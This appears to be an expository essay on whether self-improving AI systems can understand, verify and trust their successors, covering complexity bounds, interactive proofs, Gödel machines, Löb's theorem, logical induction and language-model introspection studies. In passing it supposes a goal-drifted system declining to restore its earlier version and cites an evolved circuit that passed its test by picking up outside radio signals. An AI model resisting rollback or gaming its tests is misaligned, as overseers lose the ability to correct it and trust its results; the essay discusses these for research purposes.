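We can measure both sides of Yampolskiy's comparison by counting cases. Let $C$ be the number of parts in a system, $A$ the number of cases it can check in the time it sets aside for self-analysis, and $D$ the number it needs to check. The system can analyse itself as long as $A \geq D$.

Suppose ability grows as $A = C^2$. The table compares it with two possible requirements, one that doubles with every ten added parts and one that grows in proportion to size.

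| Size $C$ | Ability $C^2$ | Exponential need $2^{C/10}$ | Proportional need $50C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 32 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,024 | 5,000 |
| 143 | 20,449 | 20,171 | 7,150 |
| 144 | 20,736 | 21,619 | 7,200 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,048,576 | 10,000 |

When the amount it needs to check grows exponentially with its size, the system can comfortably analyse itself at size 100 but loses this ability just above size 143. Yampolskiy predicted this decline, and it happens suddenly. At size 200, the system can check less than 4% of what it needs to.

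With the proportional need, by contrast, growing more complex makes the system able to analyse itself. It is too weak to do so at size 20, gains the ability at size 50, and never loses it.

These formulas are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real growth rates. If $A$ were $C^3$, the exponential need would exceed the system's ability just below size 237 instead of just above 143. But ability depends on both hardware and the program. A system that added ten parts and doubled the number of computers it rented in each round of improvement would keep up with $2^{C/10}$ for as long as it could find computers to rent.

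The amount of work self-understanding takes also depends on the question. For a system made of small modules with narrow interfaces, the work of checking that no module ever deletes a file might grow roughly in proportion to the system's size, while the work of checking some property of the whole might grow exponentially. As it grew, such a system would still be able to answer some questions about itself but not others.

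### How much complexity can a system add by itself?

So far, $C$ has meant the number of parts. If it means algorithmic complexity instead, a self-improving system that is cut off from the world hardly becomes more complex. Matt Mahoney proved this for a simple mathematical model, and Yampolskiy reports the result.

In Mahoney's model, a program $P_1$ writes a program $P_2$, which writes $P_3$, and so on, and each is better than the last at a fixed goal. The process uses no randomness and no information from outside. Anyone who wants to describe $P_n$ can therefore give the text of $P_1$ and add "produce the successor, and repeat until you have version $n$". Only the number $n$ differs from one description to the next, and writing it takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits. So, apart from a small overhead,

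$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n,$$

where $K$ is algorithmic complexity. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) uses the same idea to show that a string of $n$ ones contains little information, because a program of about $\log n$ bits can print it. A million rounds of self-improvement add about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text.

Systems can reach this limit, though not in an interesting way. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) replies to a mailing-list discussion in which Peter de Blanc imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. There are infinitely many of these machines but only finitely many with any given complexity, so eventually one must build a machine more complex than itself. The argument Yampolskiy cites, that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic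 complexity, is therefore slightly wrong, because the output can be more complex, but only by a little.

Mahoney's result is hard to reconcile with the Munchausen obstacle, which depends on the system continuing to get more complex. By version 1,000, an isolated system has gained only about ten bits of complexity. Even if each bit doubled the intelligence the system needed to understand itself, that requirement would have grown only about a thousandfold, in proportion to the number of versions.

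Algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so the result doesn't imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge, as Yampolskiy concluded. A comment on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero is a much stronger player after $10^{20}$ games than after one, but the two versions have almost the same algorithmic complexity because their source code differs only in the number of games to play.

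Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the same point with evolution in *Complexity and Intelligence*. If a program simulates $10^{44}$ competing organisms and prints out the winner, the winner's algorithmic complexity is no greater than the program's, however intricate the winner is. Yudkowsky adds that the fastest way to increase a system's algorithmic complexity is to make random changes to it, which would probably break it.

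### Outside data and logical depth

Real AI systems take in outside information, which Mahoney deliberately excluded. In a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he explained that recursive self-improvement should use no external information that wasn't available at the start, so he did not count machine learning or human education. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and an AI agent that searches the web or runs experiments keeps taking in more information. One gigabyte of incompressible data adds up to eight billion bits, compared with 20 bits for a million rounds of isolated rewriting.

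The bound therefore doesn't apply to most systems that people worry about, and their algorithmic complexity can grow a great deal. Whether this makes them harder to understand depends on what they store. For example, a system becomes far more complex in this sense if it saves a billion random numbers to a file, but we can explain the change completely by saying that the file contains random numbers and nothing reads it.

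Isolated systems can also become harder to understand in a way that algorithmic complexity doesn't measure. In the 1980s, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of this called logical depth. An object's logical depth is roughly the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest description, or from one almost as short. A million coin flips and a million alternating digits are both shallow, because the shortest program for either prints it quickly. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably very deep. A short program could compute it by checking every possible game, but it would run far longer than the age of the universe.

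Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. A self-improving AI can therefore add depth only by doing a lot of computing, but it can add a lot of depth while its algorithmic complexity barely changes. The shortest description of version 1,000 may be "version 1 after 999 rounds of self-improvement", which is almost useless as an explanation because answering a question from that description alone would require repeating all 999 rounds.

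Logical depth is closer than algorithmic complexity to what Yampolskiy seems to have had in mind, but it measures how much computation it takes to produce something from scratch. Following the result can be much easier. A search might take a thousand years to find a one-page proof that a student could then read in ten minutes. In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author as saying that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand. They proposed a separate measure of incomprehensibility, but no one has used it to track a system through repeated self-modification.

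*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a more recent measure, epiplexity, as the amount of structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, even if a short program produced it. In this sense, computation alone can create information, and a model trained on some data can contain a more complex program than the one that generated the data. An isolated self-improver could therefore produce a successor with a lot of structure that is new to the self-improver, despite Mahoney's bound. But epiplexity measures how much there is to learn about the successor, which isn't the same as how hard it is to learn.

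### Two limits that depend on complexity

The limits on self-prediction from programs like Contrary apply equally to simple and advanced systems, but two related theorems set limits that depend on complexity.

Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any consistent formal system that can express statements about algorithmic complexity, there is a number $L$ such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than $L$. Almost all long strings are more complex than that.

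The proof resembles Fenner's argument about certifying the shortest programs. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits, containing only the axioms and some search code, could look for a proof that some string has a complexity greater than a billion bits, and then print that string. If it found such a proof, the proof would be wrong, because a program of only a few thousand bits would have produced the string.

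$L$ is roughly the complexity of the axioms plus a constant. If a self-modifying system keeps its axioms and stores more and more data, its algorithmic complexity will eventually pass $L$, and from then on it can't prove how complex it has become. It can still prove an upper bound on its complexity by finding a shorter program that regenerates it. Adding axioms raises $L$, but not by much more than their length.

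This limit on self-knowledge is real, but it appears only above a certain complexity. It rarely matters, because few questions about how a system behaves depend on the exact length of its shortest description.

The second theorem is more relevant because it is about ability. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) studied programs that read the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg writes $P_n$ for the set of predictors that can learn every computable sequence whose algorithmic complexity is at most $n$. The predictors have unlimited time, memory and data.

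He first proves that any predictor in $P_n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more. The proof uses the same trick as Contrary. A program can run any predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, and the resulting sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 500 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 500 bits. Simple predictors can still learn *some* very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence of a billion random digits followed by zeros forever.

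Together with Mahoney's bound, this means that an isolated self-improver would need about $2^{500}$ rounds of improvement to reach a level of $P_n$ that requires 500 more bits than it has. Yudkowsky warns against reading too much into results of this kind. Legg's theorem makes complexity necessary for predictive power, but not sufficient, and a system that adds 500 random bits to itself won't predict anything better.

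Legg then proves that any consistent formal system rich enough to express statements of the form "this program is in $P_n$" has a threshold $m$, and that it can prove no such statement when $n$ is greater than $m$. The proof resembles Chaitin's. If the system could prove such a statement for a large $n$, a short program could search for the proof and output the predictor it identifies. But any predictor in $P_n$ has to be complex, and for large $n$ the search program is too short to produce one. Legg estimates that $m$ would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

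Of the theorems about complexity, this one comes closest to Yampolskiy's prediction. An early version of a system, in $P_{200}$, might be able to prove how powerful it is, but a later, more powerful version in $P_{5000}$ could not do so with the same axioms. The later version might still learn a great deal about itself by testing itself on millions of sequences, and Legg concludes that beyond some point, developing very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

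The threshold may also never matter for practical systems. Legg shows that a single fairly simple program, given enough time, learns to predict every sequence whose first $n$ digits can be computed within $2^n$ steps, which is a very generous limit. The sequences that require complex predictors take even longer to compute, so no one will ever see more than a short stretch of one. A system could become vastly better at predicting weather, share prices or proteins without reaching a level at which Legg's second theorem applies.

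### Checking without redoing the work

Testing a system is much easier when its answers take little computation to check. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no published method for ordinary computers can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, suggested that a program could use problems like this to judge whether a modified copy of itself was more intelligent. His main worry was how to choose the problems, because many examples of a hard type of problem are easy, and he thought picking out the hard ones would take as much intelligence as solving them.

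The answers to most questions about a large system are harder to check. If a program reports that none of a system's $2^{300}$ states breaks a rule, there is no obvious short evidence it could supply. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, can check even claims like this one. A weak computer, the verifier, questions a powerful one, the prover, and uses random choices to detect a false claim.

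One of the main techniques is the sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990. The two computers first turn the rule into a polynomial that equals 1 for every state that breaks the rule and 0 for every other. The claim that no state breaks the rule then becomes the claim that the polynomial sums to 0 over all states.

Take a system with only two switches, $x$ and $y$, and a rule that they must never both be on. The polynomial is $xy$. Only one of the four states breaks the rule, so the true total is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is 0.

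The verifier first asks for the total with $x$ left open. The correct answer is $x \cdot 0 + x \cdot 1 = x$. But the values of this formula at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 1, which would expose the false claim, so the prover has to send a wrong formula whose two values add up to 0. Suppose it sends $2x - 1$. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and substitutes it for $x$. The prover's formula gives 9, but the correct one gives 5, so the prover is committed to a second false claim, that $5y$ adds up to 9 over the two values of $y$. It has to send another wrong formula, perhaps $5y + 2$, whose two values add up to 9. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and substitutes it for $y$. The prover's formula gives 17, but the verifier computes $5 \times 3 = 15$ itself and catches the prover.

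The prover could have escaped in the first round only if the verifier had picked 1, where $x$ and $2x - 1$ are equal. This is extremely unlikely when the verifier chooses from a very large range.

With 300 switches, the protocol takes 300 rounds, and at the end the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a single point instead of looking at $2 \times 10^{90}$ states. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this technique to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. That includes the worst cases of model checking, for systems described compactly by their parts.

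The prover still has to do an exponential amount of work, which no prover could do for 300 thoroughly tangled parts. The method is useful for computations that are large but feasible. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed that for a wide class of computations that can be split into many parallel steps, an honest prover needs only moderately more time than the computation takes, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

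A self-modifying system could use this to keep a small, fixed verifier while the rest of the system grew. Version 1,000 might compute for a year, and a component no more complex than version 1 could check within minutes that version 1,000 had followed its program correctly. Hayek's premise that a device must be more complex than whatever it classifies doesn't hold for this kind of checking.

The verifier, however, learns only that a particular program, given a particular input, produced a particular output. If the program is a model checker and the input is the code of version 1,000, the output may be a useful fact about that version, such as that it never deletes a file without asking. Somebody still has to choose the property and write it down precisely, and the verifier doesn't learn from the proof why the code has it.

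## Can a system trust a successor it cannot predict?

Suppose version 999 has written the code of version 1,000 and has to decide whether to run it. If version 1,000 is much more intelligent, version 999 can't work out everything its successor will do. It might still be able to prove that whatever version 1,000 does will be acceptable. But such proofs run into a logical difficulty, even when the two versions are identical.

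### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using stored axioms about the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial code and its utility function, which measures the reward it can expect from now on. Storing a description of the code inside the code causes no regress, for the same reason that the quine doesn't.

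The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. Before the machine runs a rewrite, it needs a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The right-hand side covers every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine doesn't just take the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 days left, does one unit of work a day, and has found a rewrite that makes it 10% faster but deletes the searcher. Switching now gives 1,100 units. If the searcher would find a way to double the machine's original speed after 500 days, the machine should wait, because that gives 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 units. If finding it would take 950 days, waiting gives only 950 + 100 = 1,050 units, so the machine should switch now.

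Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". This means only that making the rewrite is better than waiting for the present searcher to find another. The rewrite may still be far worse than a program this searcher would never find. Consistency is also not enough for the proof, because a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after someone adds the false axiom that it is inconsistent. The theorem needs sound axioms, meaning axioms whose consequences are all true.

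The machine may also miss good rewrites, since it has to ignore any whose value it can't prove. The proofs may also take a very long time to find. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Schmidhuber shows that the initial searcher is slower than the best such program by at most a constant factor, but for a program 100 bits long that factor is around $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that the change is worthwhile.

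The Gödel machine has a full description of its initial program, and it can copy the present contents of part of its memory into a proof as an observed fact. Schmidhuber points out that it can't do this for everything. For instance, the pointer that marks the current instruction changes while the machine is reading it. The machine can only sometimes work out such a value by analysing its code.

### Löb's theorem

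People who use a proof system normally assume that what it proves is true. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The assumption is then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$: if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that $T$ can almost never prove this about itself:

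$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

So the only statements for which $T$ can prove its own reliability are those it can prove anyway.

This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and add the axiom that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. It can also prove that if $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ produces a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

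### Approving an equal

Now take an agent, A, that acts only when $T$ proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build B, which follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. A might reason as follows:

1. B's code shows that B takes an action only after finding a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. So if B takes some action $x$, then $T$ proves that $x$ is safe.
3. If $T$ proves that $x$ is safe, then $x$ is safe.
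4. So everything B does will be safe, and A can build it.

A can establish the first two steps by studying B's code. The third step is the assumption in Löb's theorem, with "$x$ is safe" as $\varphi$. $T$ can prove this step only for actions that $T$ can already prove safe, so A would have to go through B's possible actions and find those proofs itself, which is the work that building B was meant to avoid.

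Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, which are agents whose design repeats from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor. Even if B were an exact copy of A, and every action B took were safe and had a short proof, A still couldn't approve B in this way.

A can still approve B without relying on B's proofs, for example if the only danger is that B might delete files and B has no delete command. The obstacle applies when B's safety depends on B reasoning correctly, which is likely if B has to handle situations that A can't foresee.

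The Gödel machine has the same problem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are improvements, and unsound axioms could lead to harmful ones. To rule this out in general, the machine would have to prove that its axioms are reliable. It may be able to justify some speed-ups without such a proof, such as one that makes it finish a fixed calculation earlier, but Schmidhuber's argument doesn't show that it can do so for more open-ended ones.

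### Each version vouches for a weaker one

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Starting from an original system $T_0$, we get $T_1$ by adding the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" for every statement $\varphi$. We get $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can then complete the argument above for a successor that uses $T_2$, that successor can do the same for one that uses $T_1$, and so on down to $T_0$. The agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve any successor on the grounds that the successor's proofs are reliable. For a chain of 1,000 versions, version 1 would have to start with $T_{999}$.

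The designer can let the first agent choose the number when it builds its successor. A system that contains the axioms of every $T_n$ can approve a successor that uses $T_n$ for any $n$, so the agent could choose a million. Each later successor must then use a smaller number than the one before it. Logicians can extend the numbering beyond the finite numbers with ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

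In one respect, this is a precise version of what Yampolskiy feared. Version 1 can justify relying on its successor's reasoning, but version 1,000 can't, even though nothing went wrong in between. The loss is in the third sense of understanding, proving properties. Version 1,000 can still hold a full description of itself, predict many of its outputs and explain how it works.

The decline depends on the number of replacements, though, not on the system's complexity, which was the cause Yampolskiy had in mind. A very simple agent that copied itself 999 times without any change would lose just as much. A weaker proof system also doesn't make an agent less intelligent. $T_0$ could be strong enough for nearly all the mathematics that engineers use, and version 1,000 could be much better than version 1 at finding proofs. Version 1,000 would lack only some axioms about the reliability of proof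 systems. Even version 1 never had complete self-trust, because it could prove the next system down reliable but not its own.

### Ways around the countdown

The simplest way around this problem is for A to accept any successor that provably follows the same rule as A, instead of requiring a proof that B is safe. A can prove that B follows the rule, because the proof needs only the first step of the argument. However, A then exempts B from the standard it applies to everything else. If B has a new and better method of reasoning, it may not follow "the same rule", and A has no way to judge whether the new method is as good. Demski and Garrabrant think an agent must regard itself as just another part of the world, and such an agent would want to judge B by what B is likely to cause.

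One of the more ambitious constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, devised by Herreshoff, uses an endless sequence of systems $S_1, S_2, S_3, \ldots$ that don't get weaker. Each $S_n$ assumes that $S_{n+1}$ is reliable unless the number $n$ encodes a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. (Any text, including a proof, can be encoded as a number.) A simple calculation shows that a given $n$ doesn't encode such a proof, so an agent that uses $S_n$ can approve a successor that uses $S_{n+1}$. But none of these systems can prove that set theory is consistent, so none can rule out a break in the chain of trust at some later number, and this limitation keeps them free of contradictions.

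They still prove things that are false, as the procrastination paradox shows. Suppose someone must press a button at some time, but it doesn't matter when. A different agent is in charge each day, each built by the one before. Every agent follows the rule "press the button today unless you can prove that a later agent will press it".

Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. If today's agent trusts such a proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each has a valid proof that a later one will.

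So an agent can trust its successors too much as well as too little. The trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out would let a system put off a task forever while proving that the task would get done. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and infinite situations seem unlikely. A deadline removes the paradox, because the agent in charge on the last day has no successor to rely on and so presses the button. A small penalty for each day of delay would also help. But a system with no fixed end date could have real tasks without a deadline, such as checking its own axioms for errors, and those are easy to leave to a wiser successor.

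A second construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids the paradox for some goals. The proof system has a symbol $\kappa$ (kappa) that stands for an unspecified non-negative whole number. It also has an axiom that if the system proves a statement about $\kappa$ and $\kappa$ isn't zero, then the statement is also true of $\kappa - 1$. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen in the next $\kappa$ steps.

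Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that uses the same system and the same rule. It checks directly that building the successor is safe, which covers one step. The successor will act only with a proof that the following $\kappa$ steps are safe, and by the axiom, at least $\kappa - 1$ of them actually are. That makes $\kappa$ safe steps in total. If $\kappa$ is zero, there are no steps to check. Either way, the agent can approve the successor, and the system does not get weaker from one version to the next.

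The same method doesn't let an agent put off pressing the button. To prove that someone will press it within $\kappa$ steps, the agent must allow for the case in which $\kappa$ is zero, in which case it has to press the button now. So the method works for goals like "never do this" and blocks bad reasoning about goals like "do this eventually".

The agent can't conclude from this guarantee that the next ten steps are safe, because it can't prove that $\kappa$ is at least 10. An outsider who trusts the system can conclude this, since everything the system proves holds for every value of $\kappa$. People could therefore have more confidence in the agent than it can justify itself.

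Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) developed a principle of this kind for HOL, a logic that several proof-checking programs use. They represent a copy of HOL inside HOL and give an algorithm for linking statements in the inner copy to their counterparts outside it. With a proof that the inner copy is sound, a user can then go from "the inner copy proves $\varphi$" to $\varphi$ itself. But the soundness proof needs an extra assumption, which they describe as unavoidable and which someone has to supply from outside.

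### Trust without prediction

All these constructions share an aim that researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the idea, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out that year. An agent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares add that the usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent calculates the expected value of every option, is a poor model of this reasoning. They used agents that rely on formal proofs because these were the best available model of abstract reasoning, although they doubted that real agents would base everything they do on proofs.

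In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play at its level. But they knew how it searched through continuations and compared positions, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

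This is much like what Hayek called explaining the principle, and it is a usable explanation in the fourth sense. But such explanations have limits. The programmers knew that Deep Blue was trying to win, but they couldn't tell from that whether it would. It lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997. The programmers also tested it by having it play many games.

Deep Blue was also a favourable case because its designers had written the code that scored positions separately from the code that searched, and anyone who read both could tell what the program was for. A trained network may have no such separate parts, so version 999 could be in a worse position than Deep Blue's programmers even if it were far more intelligent.

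### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent can act without certainty. It might be 99.9% confident in its own reasoning and about as confident in a similar successor's. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoners. Armstrong didn't show that such reasoners would trust their successors.

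Ordinary probability theory isn't much help with this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner would always know whether the result of a long calculation is even or odd. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a method called logical induction that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

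Logical induction adapts an old argument for the rules of probability. If someone's beliefs break the rules, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the person will accept but is certain to lose money on. Demski and colleagues explain that this test is unfair to a reasoner with limited computing power, because a bookmaker who has calculated more can always win. Logical induction therefore requires only that the reasoner's beliefs be hard to exploit. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no simple enough betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

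A reasoner that does this comes to trust its later beliefs. Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the probability that it gives $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $m$ be a later day. One of the self-trust results is roughly

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, if the reasoner assumes on day 100 that it will be more than 90% confident of a conjecture on day 1,000, then under that assumption it is already at least about 90% confident. It doesn't have to know what calculations it will do in between. This is a fairly pure form of Vingean reflection, and it requires no stronger axioms. The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold in place of "more than $p$", because a sharp one would cause trouble with statements like "on day 1,000, I will give this statement a probability below one half".

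But the result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee anything about day 100 in particular. Demski and colleagues say the early beliefs can be almost anything, because the reasoner hasn't had time to think. The theorem also covers only a later self that is the same algorithm after more computing. It doesn't settle whether to trust a *different* algorithm, which a self-modifying system needs to know.

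Demski and colleagues try to get closer to this by studying agents that choose actions by expected utility. In their terminology, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. They consider two versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

In the first version, the agent chooses its actions for all situations in a single calculation. A proof of a few lines shows that it has no reason to modify itself. If only its outward behaviour matters, it can achieve anything a rewrite would achieve by choosing the same behaviour from the start. But this agent never has to trust a successor, because it has made every decision in advance. Demski and colleagues don't find the result very satisfying and consider such an agent unrealistic.

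The second version decides each action when the time comes, so earlier decisions have to rely on later ones, and the decisions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too and get $5 instead of $10, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

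Demski and colleagues prove that if no such coordination problems arise and each self-modification changes only one later decision, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It doesn't have to know what it will decide later, only that the decision will come from the same rule. However, the proof also assumes that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice that would be. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and admit that it comes close to violating the principle they wanted to respect.

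A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most some amount, say 0.01 units of utility, no self-modification can look better to it than leaving itself alone by more than that amount. This is reassuring for a single decision, but for the agent to stop wanting to modify itself altogether, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

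Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any given time it has seen only some of the consequences.

### Is testing enough?

Engineers test a new version of a program, release it to a few users and go back to the old version if something breaks. They rarely prove that the new version is better. Zhang and colleagues find that the self-improving AI systems people have built, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also use test scores or statistical estimates where Schmidhuber required proofs. If these methods work, the Löbian obstacle could be a problem only for unusually strict agents that nobody needs to build.

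The usual reply is that small risks add up. Suppose each modification has a 99.9% chance of leaving the system's goals intact. After 1,000 modifications, the chance that they are still intact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance after a million modifications, the system would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 100 million per modification. Showing by testing alone that the rate is that low would take roughly 300 million independent trials without a failure, even at the conventional 95% confidence level. A proof could in principle cover all the cases at once.

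This reply holds only if mistakes are permanent and go unnoticed. If the system kept its old versions and caught 99 out of every 100 harmful changes in time to undo them, the 99.9% figure would give a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications. The calculation is also accurate only if the risks are independent. A flaw in the tests might let the same kind of mistake through every time, in which case assuming that the system catches 99 out of 100 would be far too optimistic. A system whose goals had changed might also choose not to restore its old version.

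*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that even extensive testing isn't sufficient for very capable systems. Its example is an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which passed the test by amplifying signals it picked up from nearby computers.

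The example also counts against proofs, though. An engineer who had modelled the board without its ability to receive radio signals could have proved many things about the circuit, and the proofs would have been no use in the laboratory. A system that modifies itself in the real world would need both proofs, which cover every case in the model, and tests, which cover whatever conditions are present when they are run. Soares and Fallenstein ask for something broader than either, a formal understanding of why the system should work outside the tests.

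An agent can also write successors that are easy to verify, which may be enough for a single replacement. This approach helps less if version 1 needs assurance about version 1,000, whose code doesn't exist yet. That assurance would have to come from a general argument that each version chooses its successor well, and such an argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

One way to avoid this problem is to keep a part that the rest of the system can't change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a self-modifying system that accepts a change only after an independent program has checked the accompanying proof. A person, a search procedure or a language model can propose the change and write the proof. None of them has to be trustworthy, since the checker rejects bad proofs.

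Amin's demonstration is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below it, and a program can modify the level running it. In one test, a change gave meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that `(2 3 4)` means 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. A proof showed that the change only added to the language, and `(+ 1 2)` still gave 3. The system rejected another change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

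Amin explains that programs that can inspect themselves are especially hard to reason about. Normally a programmer can replace a piece of code with another that does the same job without changing anything else. But adding a single space to the quine that prints its own length changes its output. In one setting, the computer scientist Mitchell Wand showed that two pieces of code were fully interchangeable only if they were identical apart from their variable names. Amin's answer is to limit which changes the system accepts, so that proofs about it remain possible.

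The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if the proposed change passes the check one level up. Lean, the program that checks the proofs, stays the same. It never has to prove its own reliability, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, but the system also can't replace Lean with something better on its own. People have to decide whether to trust Lean and choose what the proofs must show. In the demonstration, the proofs had to show only that old programs would keep working as before.

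## Do language models know themselves better than others do?

Agents that act only on proofs are mostly theoretical, but language models are in daily use, and researchers can ask one about itself and then check the answer.

However, a model can predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. For example, a model might correctly predict that it will refuse to write a phishing email. Nearly every commercial chatbot would refuse, so the model could have based this prediction on what it has read about chatbots in general. To test whether a model has knowledge of itself, researchers compare it with a second model that has the same outside evidence, such as a list of the first model's past answers. If the first model still describes itself better than the second model describes it, it has privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the human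 example: people can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but other people can't tell without observing them.

In this research, introspection means reporting on one's own states or behaviour in a way that depends on those states. This is a looser idea than Zhang and colleagues' introspection threshold, which is about programs that simulate their own text.

### Predicting one's own answers

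In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the now-standard test. They asked a model questions such as "if you had to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6, would your answer be odd or even?", which it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Separately, they had it continue the sequence and checked its answer.

Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall.

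The likely mechanism is what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Llama begins to compute its answer to the number puzzle and then works out whether that number is even, without writing the number down. GPT-4o can only compute its own answer and adjust it using what it has learned about Llama. Self-simulation is real self-prediction, but it should work only when the network can compute the answer in one go. That fits the failures Binder and colleagues report on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

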